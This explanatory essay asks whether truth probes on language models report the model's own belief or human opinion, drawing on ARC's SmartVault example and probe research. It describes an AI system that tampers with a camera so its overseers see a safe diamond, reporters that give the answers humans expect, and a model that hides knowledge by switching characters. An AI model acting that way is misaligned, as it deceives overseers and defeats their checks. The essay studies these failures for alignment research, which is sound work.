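# Does a truth readout report what a language model believes or what a human would believe?

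## Background: truth readouts and the two reporters

A truth readout is any learned procedure that uses a language model's internal activity or its answers to judge whether the model treats a statement as true. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model has learned is some version of asking it. But Burns, Ye and colleagues point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and one trained to produce text people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. They proposed looking for knowledge in the model's internal activity instead.

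A readout of this sort may be right about every statement its builders can check, whether it tracks what the model believes or what a human would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known illustration of this ambiguity, a story about a diamond and a security camera. The predictor in that story forecasts video, so applying the story to language models requires knowing how they work and how researchers read them.

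### Next-token predictors, activations and probes

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to lower a penalty called the loss. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The likelihood of a passage is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

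The statements a language model finds likely are often true, but not always. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured how closely likelihood and truth correlate in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the correlation between log probability and truth was .85. With "not" inserted, it was −.63, because the model rates "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlation fell from .95 to −.89 with negation.

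The model turns input text into output probabilities through successive layers of computation. At each layer, it computes activations, a long list of numbers for each token, which later layers use and modify. The output probabilities depend on the input only through these activations, so anything the model has worked out about Paris can affect the prediction only through them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while leaving the model alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, it picks out one direction in the space of activations and asks how far along that direction a statement lies. Marks and Tegmark wrote thousands of simple statements with known truth values, ran them through the model and recorded the activations over the closing punctuation mark.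 They chose that position because swapping activations there between runs changed whether the model went on to label the statement true or false. Their simplest probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, subtracts the average for the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as its direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation for a new statement, minus the dataset's mean, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The more usual method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the two classes. With both methods, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

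Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. The other common score, AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. For example, if a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the five correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. The probe ranks five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83. Both scores measure how well the probe agrees with labels that someone has to supply.

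Some truth readouts use a model's responses instead of its activations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's latent belief from a large number of its responses, and finds that for the best models, directly asking once for a probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference. It is also ambiguous whose belief these readouts track.

### The SmartVault

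The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room on camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many candidate sequences, scores each forecast with a model trained on human ratings, and carries out the sequence whose forecast scores highest.

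Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the forecast footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera produces footage as reassuring as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because it seems unwise to keep trying to outdo one's own security system.

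"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using the predictor's internal computation to find out whether the diamond is still there. To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the diamond has gone, the predictor must somewhere represent whatever makes the camera do so, even though this doesn't appear in the footage. The proposal adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations they can judge with confidence, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering with sensors is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

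### Two ways to answer the same question

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues assume in their test case that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Some variables may be coarse, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others fine, such as the voltage on a particular wire.

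The predictor first fixes two variables, the first part of the video and the action sequence. It then computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables given those two. Finally, it reads off the probabilities for the second part of the video, which are its forecast. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must already be represented in the joint probabilities from the second step.

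The humans who write the training labels also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one, built from their own concepts. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the probable values of the other variables in their net, and use the relevant ones to answer the question.

A reporter has to turn the predictor's computation into an answer a person can use. One way to do this is with a direct reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator. It computes the value of each variable in the human's net from the predictor's variables. For example, the human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

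The other reporter, the human simulator, uses much less of the predictor. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net, runs the inference a human would run, and gives the answer a human would reach.

Christiano had put the contrast in symbols in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Write ω for the observations, s for a course of events as the human's model describes it, P for the human's probabilities and O(s) for what the camera would show if s happened. The same letters with a prime belong to the AI's model, and c is the correspondence that carries the AI's description over into the human's. For a question q, the two policies are:

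HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

All the inference happens in the human's model in the first line, whereas in the second it happens in the AI's model and c translates the result. Nobody knows how to write c down in general. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist.

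They do give one fully explicit case, in which it is clear what honest translation would be. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. Each object is a specific pattern of cells. When asked how likely such an object is to be at a certain place and time, the direct reporter adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the pattern there at that time. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts, works out which objects a person would infer from the counts, and reports that.

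### Where the two reporters part

Suppose the SmartVault AI finds that repeatedly reading one memory location corrupts adjacent ones, and that this is a first step towards making the camera show an undisturbed diamond. The technique relies on facts about the hardware that no human evaluator understands. Both reporters then answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four situations.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
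|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a crude painted screen | A screen with a visible rip | No | No |
| The thief takes it after the memory trick | The diamond | No | Yes |

The top three situations can go into the training set, because a person can label them correctly. Both reporters give the same answers on all three, so they have the same loss, and gradient descent on them does not favor either reporter. The bottom row is a disagreement case, a question on which the rival readings of a reporter predict different verdicts. Adding it to the training set would make matters worse, because the person labelling it would write "yes" and training would penalize the direct reporter for its correct answer. In the notation of Christiano's post, the correspondence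 c maps a real cat to a real cat and a hacked picture of a cat to a hacked picture, while the human simulator's indirect route maps both to a real cat.

The appendix to the ARC report gives numbers for a variant in which the humans already suspect that the camera might be tampered with. Ordinarily, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber, and there is a 1% chance that the camera is tampered with to show a safe diamond. When the action sequence includes the memory trick, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while a human, who can notice the trick but not its significance, still assigns 1%. The predictor then predicts reassuring footage about half the time. A human who saw that footage would consider a real rescue and a tampered camera equally likely, so the human simulator reports a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. The direct reporter reports 1%. If the system chose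 plans by the human simulator's answers, it would tend to choose ones with the memory trick, because the trick would appear to raise the diamond's chance of being safe from about 1% to 25% even though it does nothing to stop the robber.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. They call this a simplification, and no one thinks a large neural network reasons so neatly. They defend the assumption on the grounds that they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one coherent case in which a method could fail is enough to reject it. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter any easier to get. Their argument shows that training can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would, which has to be determined by experiment for each readout and model. Most of the ARC report discusses possible remedies,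 chiefly better labels and penalties on the wrong kind of reporter, and gives a counterexample to each.

### From camera footage to text

For a language model, the text so far replaces the footage, the next token replaces the next frame, and the probe replaces the reporter. A hidden theft corresponds to a statement that people would misjudge but the model could judge correctly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem for a chatbot, where rewarding answers that the questioner accepts does not favor the truth over what the questioner already believes.

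Unlike camera footage, text is written by people, and what they write depends on what they believe. A model that forecasts text well therefore probably needs some representation of human belief. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls the direct reporter the "intended policy" and treats the human simulator as one form of the "instrumental policy". It lists the model's ability to predict humans as one reason to expect the instrumental policy, since an AI can reuse the machinery it already has for predicting humans but may have to build the machinery for honest translation from scratch. The ARC report sets this point aside because a reporter prevented from using the predictor's model of humans could still build its own.

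A linear probe computes one weighted sum, which is far too little to simulate a person's reasoning. It can therefore act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed something like human opinion and represents it along a direction the probe can find. Christiano and colleagues touch on this possibility when they discuss reading a model's beliefs from single neurons, where the neuron found might represent "human thinks there is a diamond". Whether a probe reports human opinion thus depends largely on what the model represents, which researchers can investigate. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to estimate what is believed from a given agent's perspective. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer differently for two characters,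 Alice and Bob, and examined whether each character's knowledge stays readable in the activations when that character is absent. If it did not, there would be no direct way to extract truthful answers while the model was answering as the untruthful character.

Ordinary tests of a truth probe, such as Marks and Tegmark's, do little to show whether it reports what the model believes or what a human would believe. Their curated statements are about which country a city is in, what common Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. Almost everyone who understands these statements judges them correctly, so a probe for truth and a probe for common opinion would give the same answer on nearly all of them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge as a limitation that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

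## What "the model's belief" could mean, and what it must be told apart from

Common belief is only one of the things a probe could track instead of truth. To train and test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. Most of the true ones are also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists.

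### Five readings of one verdict

When a readout marks a statement as true, its builders hope that it reports the model's belief, meaning that the model itself treats the statement as true. People disagree about what this requires, but it roughly means that the model has information about the matter and relies on it.

The readout might instead report common human opinion, which is what most people would say. There is some evidence that models represent opinion separately from truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed in a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. Or the readout might report a reliable source's opinion, which is the answer you would get from the best available human source, such as a specialist or a good encyclopedia.

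The readout might also report the opinion of the active speaker, the writer or character whose words the model is currently predicting. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how the text before a statement affects a probe's output for that statement. In one example, taken from a school science question, the text calls the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere either correct or incorrect, then says that New York's shortest day is in December. Calling the premise incorrect should make "December" less credible if the model goes along with the text, but should make no difference if the model relies on its own knowledge of geography. Schouten and colleagues scored probes against both expectations, which no probe can fully meet at once. Relevant premises generally changed the probes' outputs, but irrelevant ones often did too.

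Finally, the readout might report likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the sentence as text. The truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* work well on datasets they were not trained on, but they may still track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

The six statements below, each in a particular context, distinguish the five readings. Likelihood is "high" if, in that context, the model assigns the statement a higher probability than its denial.

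| Statement and context | Model's belief | Common opinion | Reliable source | Active speaker | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception: "People use only 10% of their brains", from a believer selling a memory course | False | True | False | True | High |
| A fact only experts know: "The hippo's closest living relatives are whales", in a zoology textbook | True | False | True | True | High |
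| A consensus the model has evidence against: "These two common medicines are safe together", in a medical guideline | False | True | True | True | High |
| A question no human can answer: "This new protein binds to that drug", in the plan for the first experiment on it | True | No opinion | Unknown | Unknown | About even |
| A role-played falsehood: "The Earth is flat", from a character who believes it | False | False | False | True | High |
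| A role-played lie: "Lisbon is the capital of Spain", from a prankster to a lost tourist | False | False | False | False | High |

The flat-earther and the prankster both say something false, and the model should assign their words a high probability in both cases. Only the flat-earther believes what they say, so comparing the two cases shows whether a readout tracks the speaker's opinion or the likelihood of the words.

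The column for the model's belief shows what a well-informed model would believe. If the model believed the myth about brains, it would agree with the public, and we could not use that statement to distinguish its belief from common opinion. For the medicines, suppose the model has read thousands of case reports that together show the combination harms some patients, and that nobody has put these reports together. For the protein, suppose it can predict binding from patterns that no biologist has noticed.

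A question that humans cannot answer helps distinguish the model's beliefs from human beliefs only if the model can answer it. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", on which neither a model nor an astronomer could reasonably have a firm belief. Readouts of the model's belief and of expert opinion should therefore both be near 50%. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using such statements to check calibration, since a confident readout must be tracking something other than belief.

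### Why the reliable source is the hardest rival

In the table, the reliable source and the model's belief differ only on the medicines and the protein. Wherever people know the answer, the best source gives it and a well-informed model believes it. Anyone checking the data would see a label that contradicted the best source as a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues encountered this rival while trying to rule out the human simulator with better labels. In one proposal, a person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. Training penalizes a reporter that copies this observer, because it gets the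 example wrong, but a reporter that copies a more careful observer, who checks all hundred vulnerabilities, gets it right.

Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants help people do science faster, so that the operator can use ideas no unaided person would have had. A reporter that reasons like an unaided person, however careful, would no longer fit all the labels, but one that reasons like the best-informed person science can produce still would. It would fail only when the SmartVault AI used something that even this person did not understand. They think such gaps are plausible because gradient descent may find some kinds of knowledge more easily than science does. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why.

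Better labels therefore eliminate weak human simulators but leave strong ones. For a language model, the strongest would be a readout that always matches the best expert's judgment. Such a readout would be useful for catching a model that repeated the myth about brains to please someone, but it would still classify the two medicines as safe.

### What would make an internal state a belief

Christiano and colleagues do not need a full theory of belief, because they ask only when a reporter has clearly failed. They set three conditions:

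- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete that people can easily understand, and that the case is a central example rather than a borderline one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

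All three conditions hold if the predictor forecasts reassuring footage because a convincing fake will replace the diamond, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. They could also hold for the medicines. Suppose the model, given the first half of each patient's record, correctly predicts more internal bleeding in patients who take both medicines. If it also answers that the combination is safe, its answer contradicts the harm its forecasts depend on. The conditions leave out questions where it is unclear what the right answer would be. Christiano and colleagues accept this and call their version of the problem "narrow".

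Herrmann and Levinstein want criteria for the internal state itself. Researchers usually measure human belief through behavior, for example by offering someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and inferring from the choice which they consider more probable. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want it, but researchers can inspect and edit everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag to help determine the output. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

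The first is accuracy. A readout should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein relate this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, so "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" cannot go into the test set, even though people would like to know what a model thinks about them.

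Coherence requires the verdicts to respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The readout should also work on combinations of statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so the readout should not judge both statements true or both false. But many things besides belief are coherent. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is whether most Westerners believe a sentence.

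Uniformity requires the same way of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This is partly for researchers' benefit. If a model tracked the truth with a different mechanism for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would still grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but nobody could train a probe on familiar subjects and trust it on a new one. Marks and Tegmark sometimes found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

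The last requirement is use: the model must rely on the representation in the way a believer relies on a belief. In their example, a model has to advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it now recommends the newspaper. This would be evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief. Broader tests are difficult because nobody has a good overall understanding of how a language model arrives at its output. True beliefs are also as useful for deceiving as for informing, so a model's behavior depends on more than its beliefs.

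These requirements count against some of the rivals. Likelihood does badly on coherence, because negation can reverse its relation to truth, and common opinion is less accurate where misconceptions are widespread. The reliable source does well on accuracy, coherence and uniformity, because good reference works are mostly right and consistent, and cover nearly everything. It may also do well on use, because a model that predicts expert writing needs some representation of expert opinion, and editing that representation would change many of the model's answers.

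The medicines example suggests a more precise test of use. If researchers could find and edit the model's belief that the combination is harmful, its forecasts of what happens to patients should change, whereas editing its representation of medical opinion should change its forecasts of what guidelines say. The test requires a case where the model's belief differs from medical opinion, and such cases are hard to find.

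### Whether a predictor has beliefs of its own

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, question the assumption made so far that a language model can have beliefs. They argue that only the characters it plays, which they call simulacra, can be said to have them. They distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the trained predictor and the machinery that generates text from it. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the model plays it convincingly. In their view, the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions", and there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

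Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A human player thinks of an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the other player gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object, but regenerating the reply may produce a different one that fits equally well. They think of the chatbot's character similarly, as a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows.

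Shanahan and colleagues apply this to a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which says that France are the world champions. They prefer to say that the model is playing a helpful, truthful character who believes this because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have, rather than that the model itself has a false belief.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic describe modern chatbots in similar terms. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to simulate many different characters. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot through further training, which refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, the model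 needs to represent what Linda and David each believe and want. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to Linda, David and the Assistant, but they say that attributing beliefs to the language model itself may be "fraught".

One argument for this objection is that a predictor cannot have beliefs because it only predicts text. Shanahan wrote in an earlier paper that a bare language model has no real knowledge, since predicting sequences is fundamentally all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective does not determine how the system meets it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some areas and some of the time. A predictor may similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

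Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says his claim was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and that he never meant to make a metaphysical claim about whether language models have beliefs. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that go and find things out, such as someone who looks into a pot to see whether it is full of water. A chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do this, but the word fits better as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and finally a body. Marks and colleagues mention a coding assistant that searches a code base for missing information as an example of goal-directed behavior. Such an assistant can already find some things out, so the word fits it better than it fits a text-only chatbot.

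Shanahan also accepts that it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model. This makes the objection less damaging to truth readouts, since they are largely meant to find encoded knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account itself depends on something like encoded knowledge, because it explains false statements made "in good faith" by saying that the model is playing a truthful character but has incorrect information encoded in its weights. They suggest recognizing such statements by regenerating the answer several times. Made-up answers will vary widely in meaning, whereas encoded misinformation will produce much the same answer each time. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but asking it the same question in different contexts is likely to expose it.

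Marks and colleagues rely on a similar distinction. They imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may also think that water boils at 50°C. To tell which, we have to consider what the author knows as well as what the character believes. They suggest that when a chatbot miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", it is probably because the underlying language model does not know the number. If we can sensibly say that the language model lacks this knowledge, we should also be able to say that it has other knowledge.

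Characters also may not fully account for a chatbot's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. On heads, the model will get a harmless puzzle about dice, and on tails, it will have to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this experiment, the model consistently favored the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the original predictor that Anthropic built it from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

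This result is evidence against the view that a trained chatbot is still purely a predictor, but it does not show that the language model has a mind of its own. Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other characters the model plays. They also found that, outside conversations, trained models mostly continue text as ordinary predictors would. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a code file and continued the file. The coin experiment also measured preferences. A similar experiment on beliefs would have to show that what the Assistant takes to be true affects text in other voices.

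### What is left of the ambiguity if the objection holds

If Shanahan and colleagues are right that only characters have beliefs, one could redefine the model's belief as the Assistant's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does something close to this when it defines default belief as the stance that the ordinary assistant character states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This makes belief easier to measure, but it brings the model's belief closer to the reliable source's opinion. The Assistant is supposed to be knowledgeable and truthful, so the model may work out what the Assistant believes by predicting what a knowledgeable and truthful person would believe. In the case of the medicines, such a person would believe the guideline.

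The model's forecasts of patient records would still depend on the harm. The objection therefore doesn't remove Christiano and colleagues' problem, which concerns information that affects a system's predictions but is missing from its answers. We can ask what the SmartVault's predictor has inferred about the diamond without deciding whether it has beliefs in the full human sense.

A language model's answers can leave out information the model has even when no character it plays is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, who pretends not to know what happened. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob,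 who sincerely doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A readout of the active speaker's beliefs would detect no dishonesty in Bob, but a readout of the information available to the model could still find the Olympic results.

On some questions, though, the objection may mean that the model has no belief for a truth readout to report. Perhaps a model can write convincingly both as an economist who accepts Keynesian economics and as one who rejects it, without any of its predictions depending on which of them is right. If its own answer also changes each time someone regenerates it, as the object can in a game of twenty questions, there may be no fact about what the model believes, even though a probe would still return a number.

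## Why accuracy cannot separate the model's belief from human opinion

On most factual questions, a well-informed model probably does have something worth calling a belief. The usual evidence that a readout reports this belief is a high score on statements with known answers. The argument that such a score is weak evidence goes like this:

1. A direct reporter and a human simulator give the same verdict on every statement except the disagreement cases.
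2. A readout's accuracy depends only on its verdicts and the labels. How it reached the verdicts makes no difference.
3. People write the labels. The disagreement cases are statements that people misjudge or cannot judge, so a test set will contain few of them, or will contain them with the wrong label.
4. Therefore, the direct reporter and the human simulator get almost the same score, or the human simulator gets the higher one.

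The claims about verdicts and accuracy follow from the definitions, but the claim about labels is empirical and can be false. Researchers can look up facts that most people get wrong, such as the hippo's relation to whales, and label them correctly. This adds disagreement cases to the test, but they can only provide evidence against the readout reporting common opinion. A readout that simulates a zoologist would still match every label. How much researchers can learn from a score therefore depends on how many disagreement cases the test contains and who labels them.

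### How far a few disagreement cases can move a score

Take a test of N statements and two readouts, A and B, that disagree on a fraction d of them. Wherever A and B agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those statements add the same amount to both scores. Only the dN statements on which they disagree can create a difference, which is largest when one readout is right on all of them. So, whatever the labels are:

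|accuracy(A) − accuracy(B)| ≤ d

Every label is either "true" or "false", so on each disagreement case exactly one of the two readouts matches the label. If A matches it on a share w of these cases, then:

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = dw − d(1 − w) = d(2w − 1)

The difference is d if A is right on all the disagreement cases, and zero if it is right on half of them. This holds for any subject matter and any kind of readout.

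For example, suppose a test has 1,000 statements, and the model's belief differs from human opinion on 20 of them. The model is right on all 20, and the model and humans are both right on the other 980. A perfect direct reporter would score 100% and a perfect human simulator 98%. Real readouts make errors, so suppose that each one gives the opposite of its intended verdict on a random 5% of statements. The expected results are:

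| | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 980 shared statements | 931 | 931 |
| Matches on the 20 disagreement cases, correct labels | 19 | 1 |
| Accuracy with correct labels | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Matches on the 20 disagreement cases, human labels | 1 | 19 |
| Accuracy with human labels | 93.2% | 95.0% |

With correct labels, the expected gap is 1.8 points instead of 2, because random errors make the direct reporter get one disagreement case wrong and the human simulator get one right. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores typically varies by about one point by chance on a test of this size.

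A researcher usually has one probe with one score and doesn't know the probe's error rate in advance. A score of 93.2% is equally consistent with a human simulator that makes 5% random errors and a direct reporter that makes 6.8% random errors. Adding more statements in the same proportions would make the score more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

The 20 disagreement cases do distinguish a direct reporter from a human simulator. A direct reporter with a 5% error rate should get about 19 of them right, and a human simulator about 1. The direct reporter would get 10 or fewer right less than once in ten million tests. But the researcher has to know which statements are disagreement cases and what the right answers are, and the test only works if the model believes those answers.

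Measuring how often a readout agrees with people doesn't help much either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a similar problem in measuring how alike two models are, since accurate models agree more often by chance than inaccurate ones. If two readouts are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right on 90.25% of statements and both wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. At 60% accuracy, they would agree on only 52%. A probe may therefore match human answers nine times out of ten only because the probe and the humans are both usually right.

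### Labels that repeat human mistakes

Now suppose the people who misjudge the 20 statements also write the labels. The model's belief is still right, but the direct reporter now scores 93.2% and the human simulator 95%. A researcher who picks the higher-scoring probe will pick the human simulator. Training will also tend to produce the human simulator, because gradient descent lowers the loss by fitting the labels.

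If the labels repeat only some of the mistakes, the two readouts have the same expected accuracy when 10 of the 20 labels are wrong, and the human simulator scores higher when 11 are wrong. This simulator predicts common opinion. A perfect simulator of the labelers themselves would match every label, so a single mistake in the labels would put it ahead of a perfect direct reporter. Christiano and colleagues conclude that ruling out this advantage requires, in some sense, zero systematic error.

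A readout can learn to predict a labeler's systematic errors, but not random ones such as occasionally pressing the wrong key. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's errors but not all. They think a model is more likely to reproduce errors that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with whatever the user says.

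Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the problem to how people produce labels. In its example, one person puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and another classifies it and presses a button. They want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, but the second person's classification and button press directly determine the label. A model of that person's judgment can predict the labels better than a model of strawberries, because it also predicts the person's mistakes.

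Christiano and colleagues think there are several promising ways to reduce or tolerate labeling errors:

- Penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. The training procedure generates an alternative answer, and the original incurs a loss only if the person judges it unambiguously worse. This makes arbitrary human choices harmless, but it is hard to apply to probabilities. If the diamond does stay in the room, it is not clear that a forecast of 10% was unambiguously worse than one of 90%.
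- Train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong. If the labeler is no longer sure, they make no judgment. This seems feasible because a system that can predict both the truth and human judgments should be able to see where they come apart.
- Use fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough to train the direct reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas a billion examples without a single mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion.
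- Find the labels that do the damage. Given some disagreement cases kept out of training, researchers could trace which training examples most influence the reporter's answers to them, then check those examples again or discard them.

The first two remedies mostly replace wrong labels with missing ones. This removes the human simulator's advantage but leaves the two reporters tied. Christiano and colleagues regard that tie as the more fundamental obstacle, so they discuss labeling errors only in an appendix.

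### Better labels and the reporters that survive them

Accuracy can separate the model's belief from human opinion only if the training set includes situations that would fool an ordinary observer but are still labeled correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get such examples, and for each they describe a bad reporter that fits the new labels.

The simplest way, described above, is for the SmartVault's operator to try to fool an observer and then label what happened. This does not rule out a reporter that copies a more careful observer. That reporter will still miss some tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it will miss only those the predictor also failed to recognize, which the direct reporter gets wrong too. If so, no training example gives the direct reporter an advantage.

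After training, the two reporters can still give different answers about something like the memory trick. A human operator could produce that sequence of actions only by luck and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. A reporter that predicts what the operator would say will therefore report that the diamond is safe.

The next proposal is to give the operator AI assistants that speed up science. Several research programs aim to make such assistants trustworthy by training AI systems only on tasks that can be broken down into parts small enough for a person to check directly. Christiano and colleagues assume that these programs succeed and that the assistants report their findings honestly.

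The surviving reporter reasons like the best-informed person that this science could produce. Whether such a person would know less than the SmartVault AI depends on how much computation the method can use. Christiano and colleagues want the method to take only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, so that developers aren't tempted to skip it. Their counterexample relies on the assumption that, within this limit, gradient descent can learn things that science cannot. They accept that the counterexample would fail if someone showed otherwise, but they don't see how anyone would.

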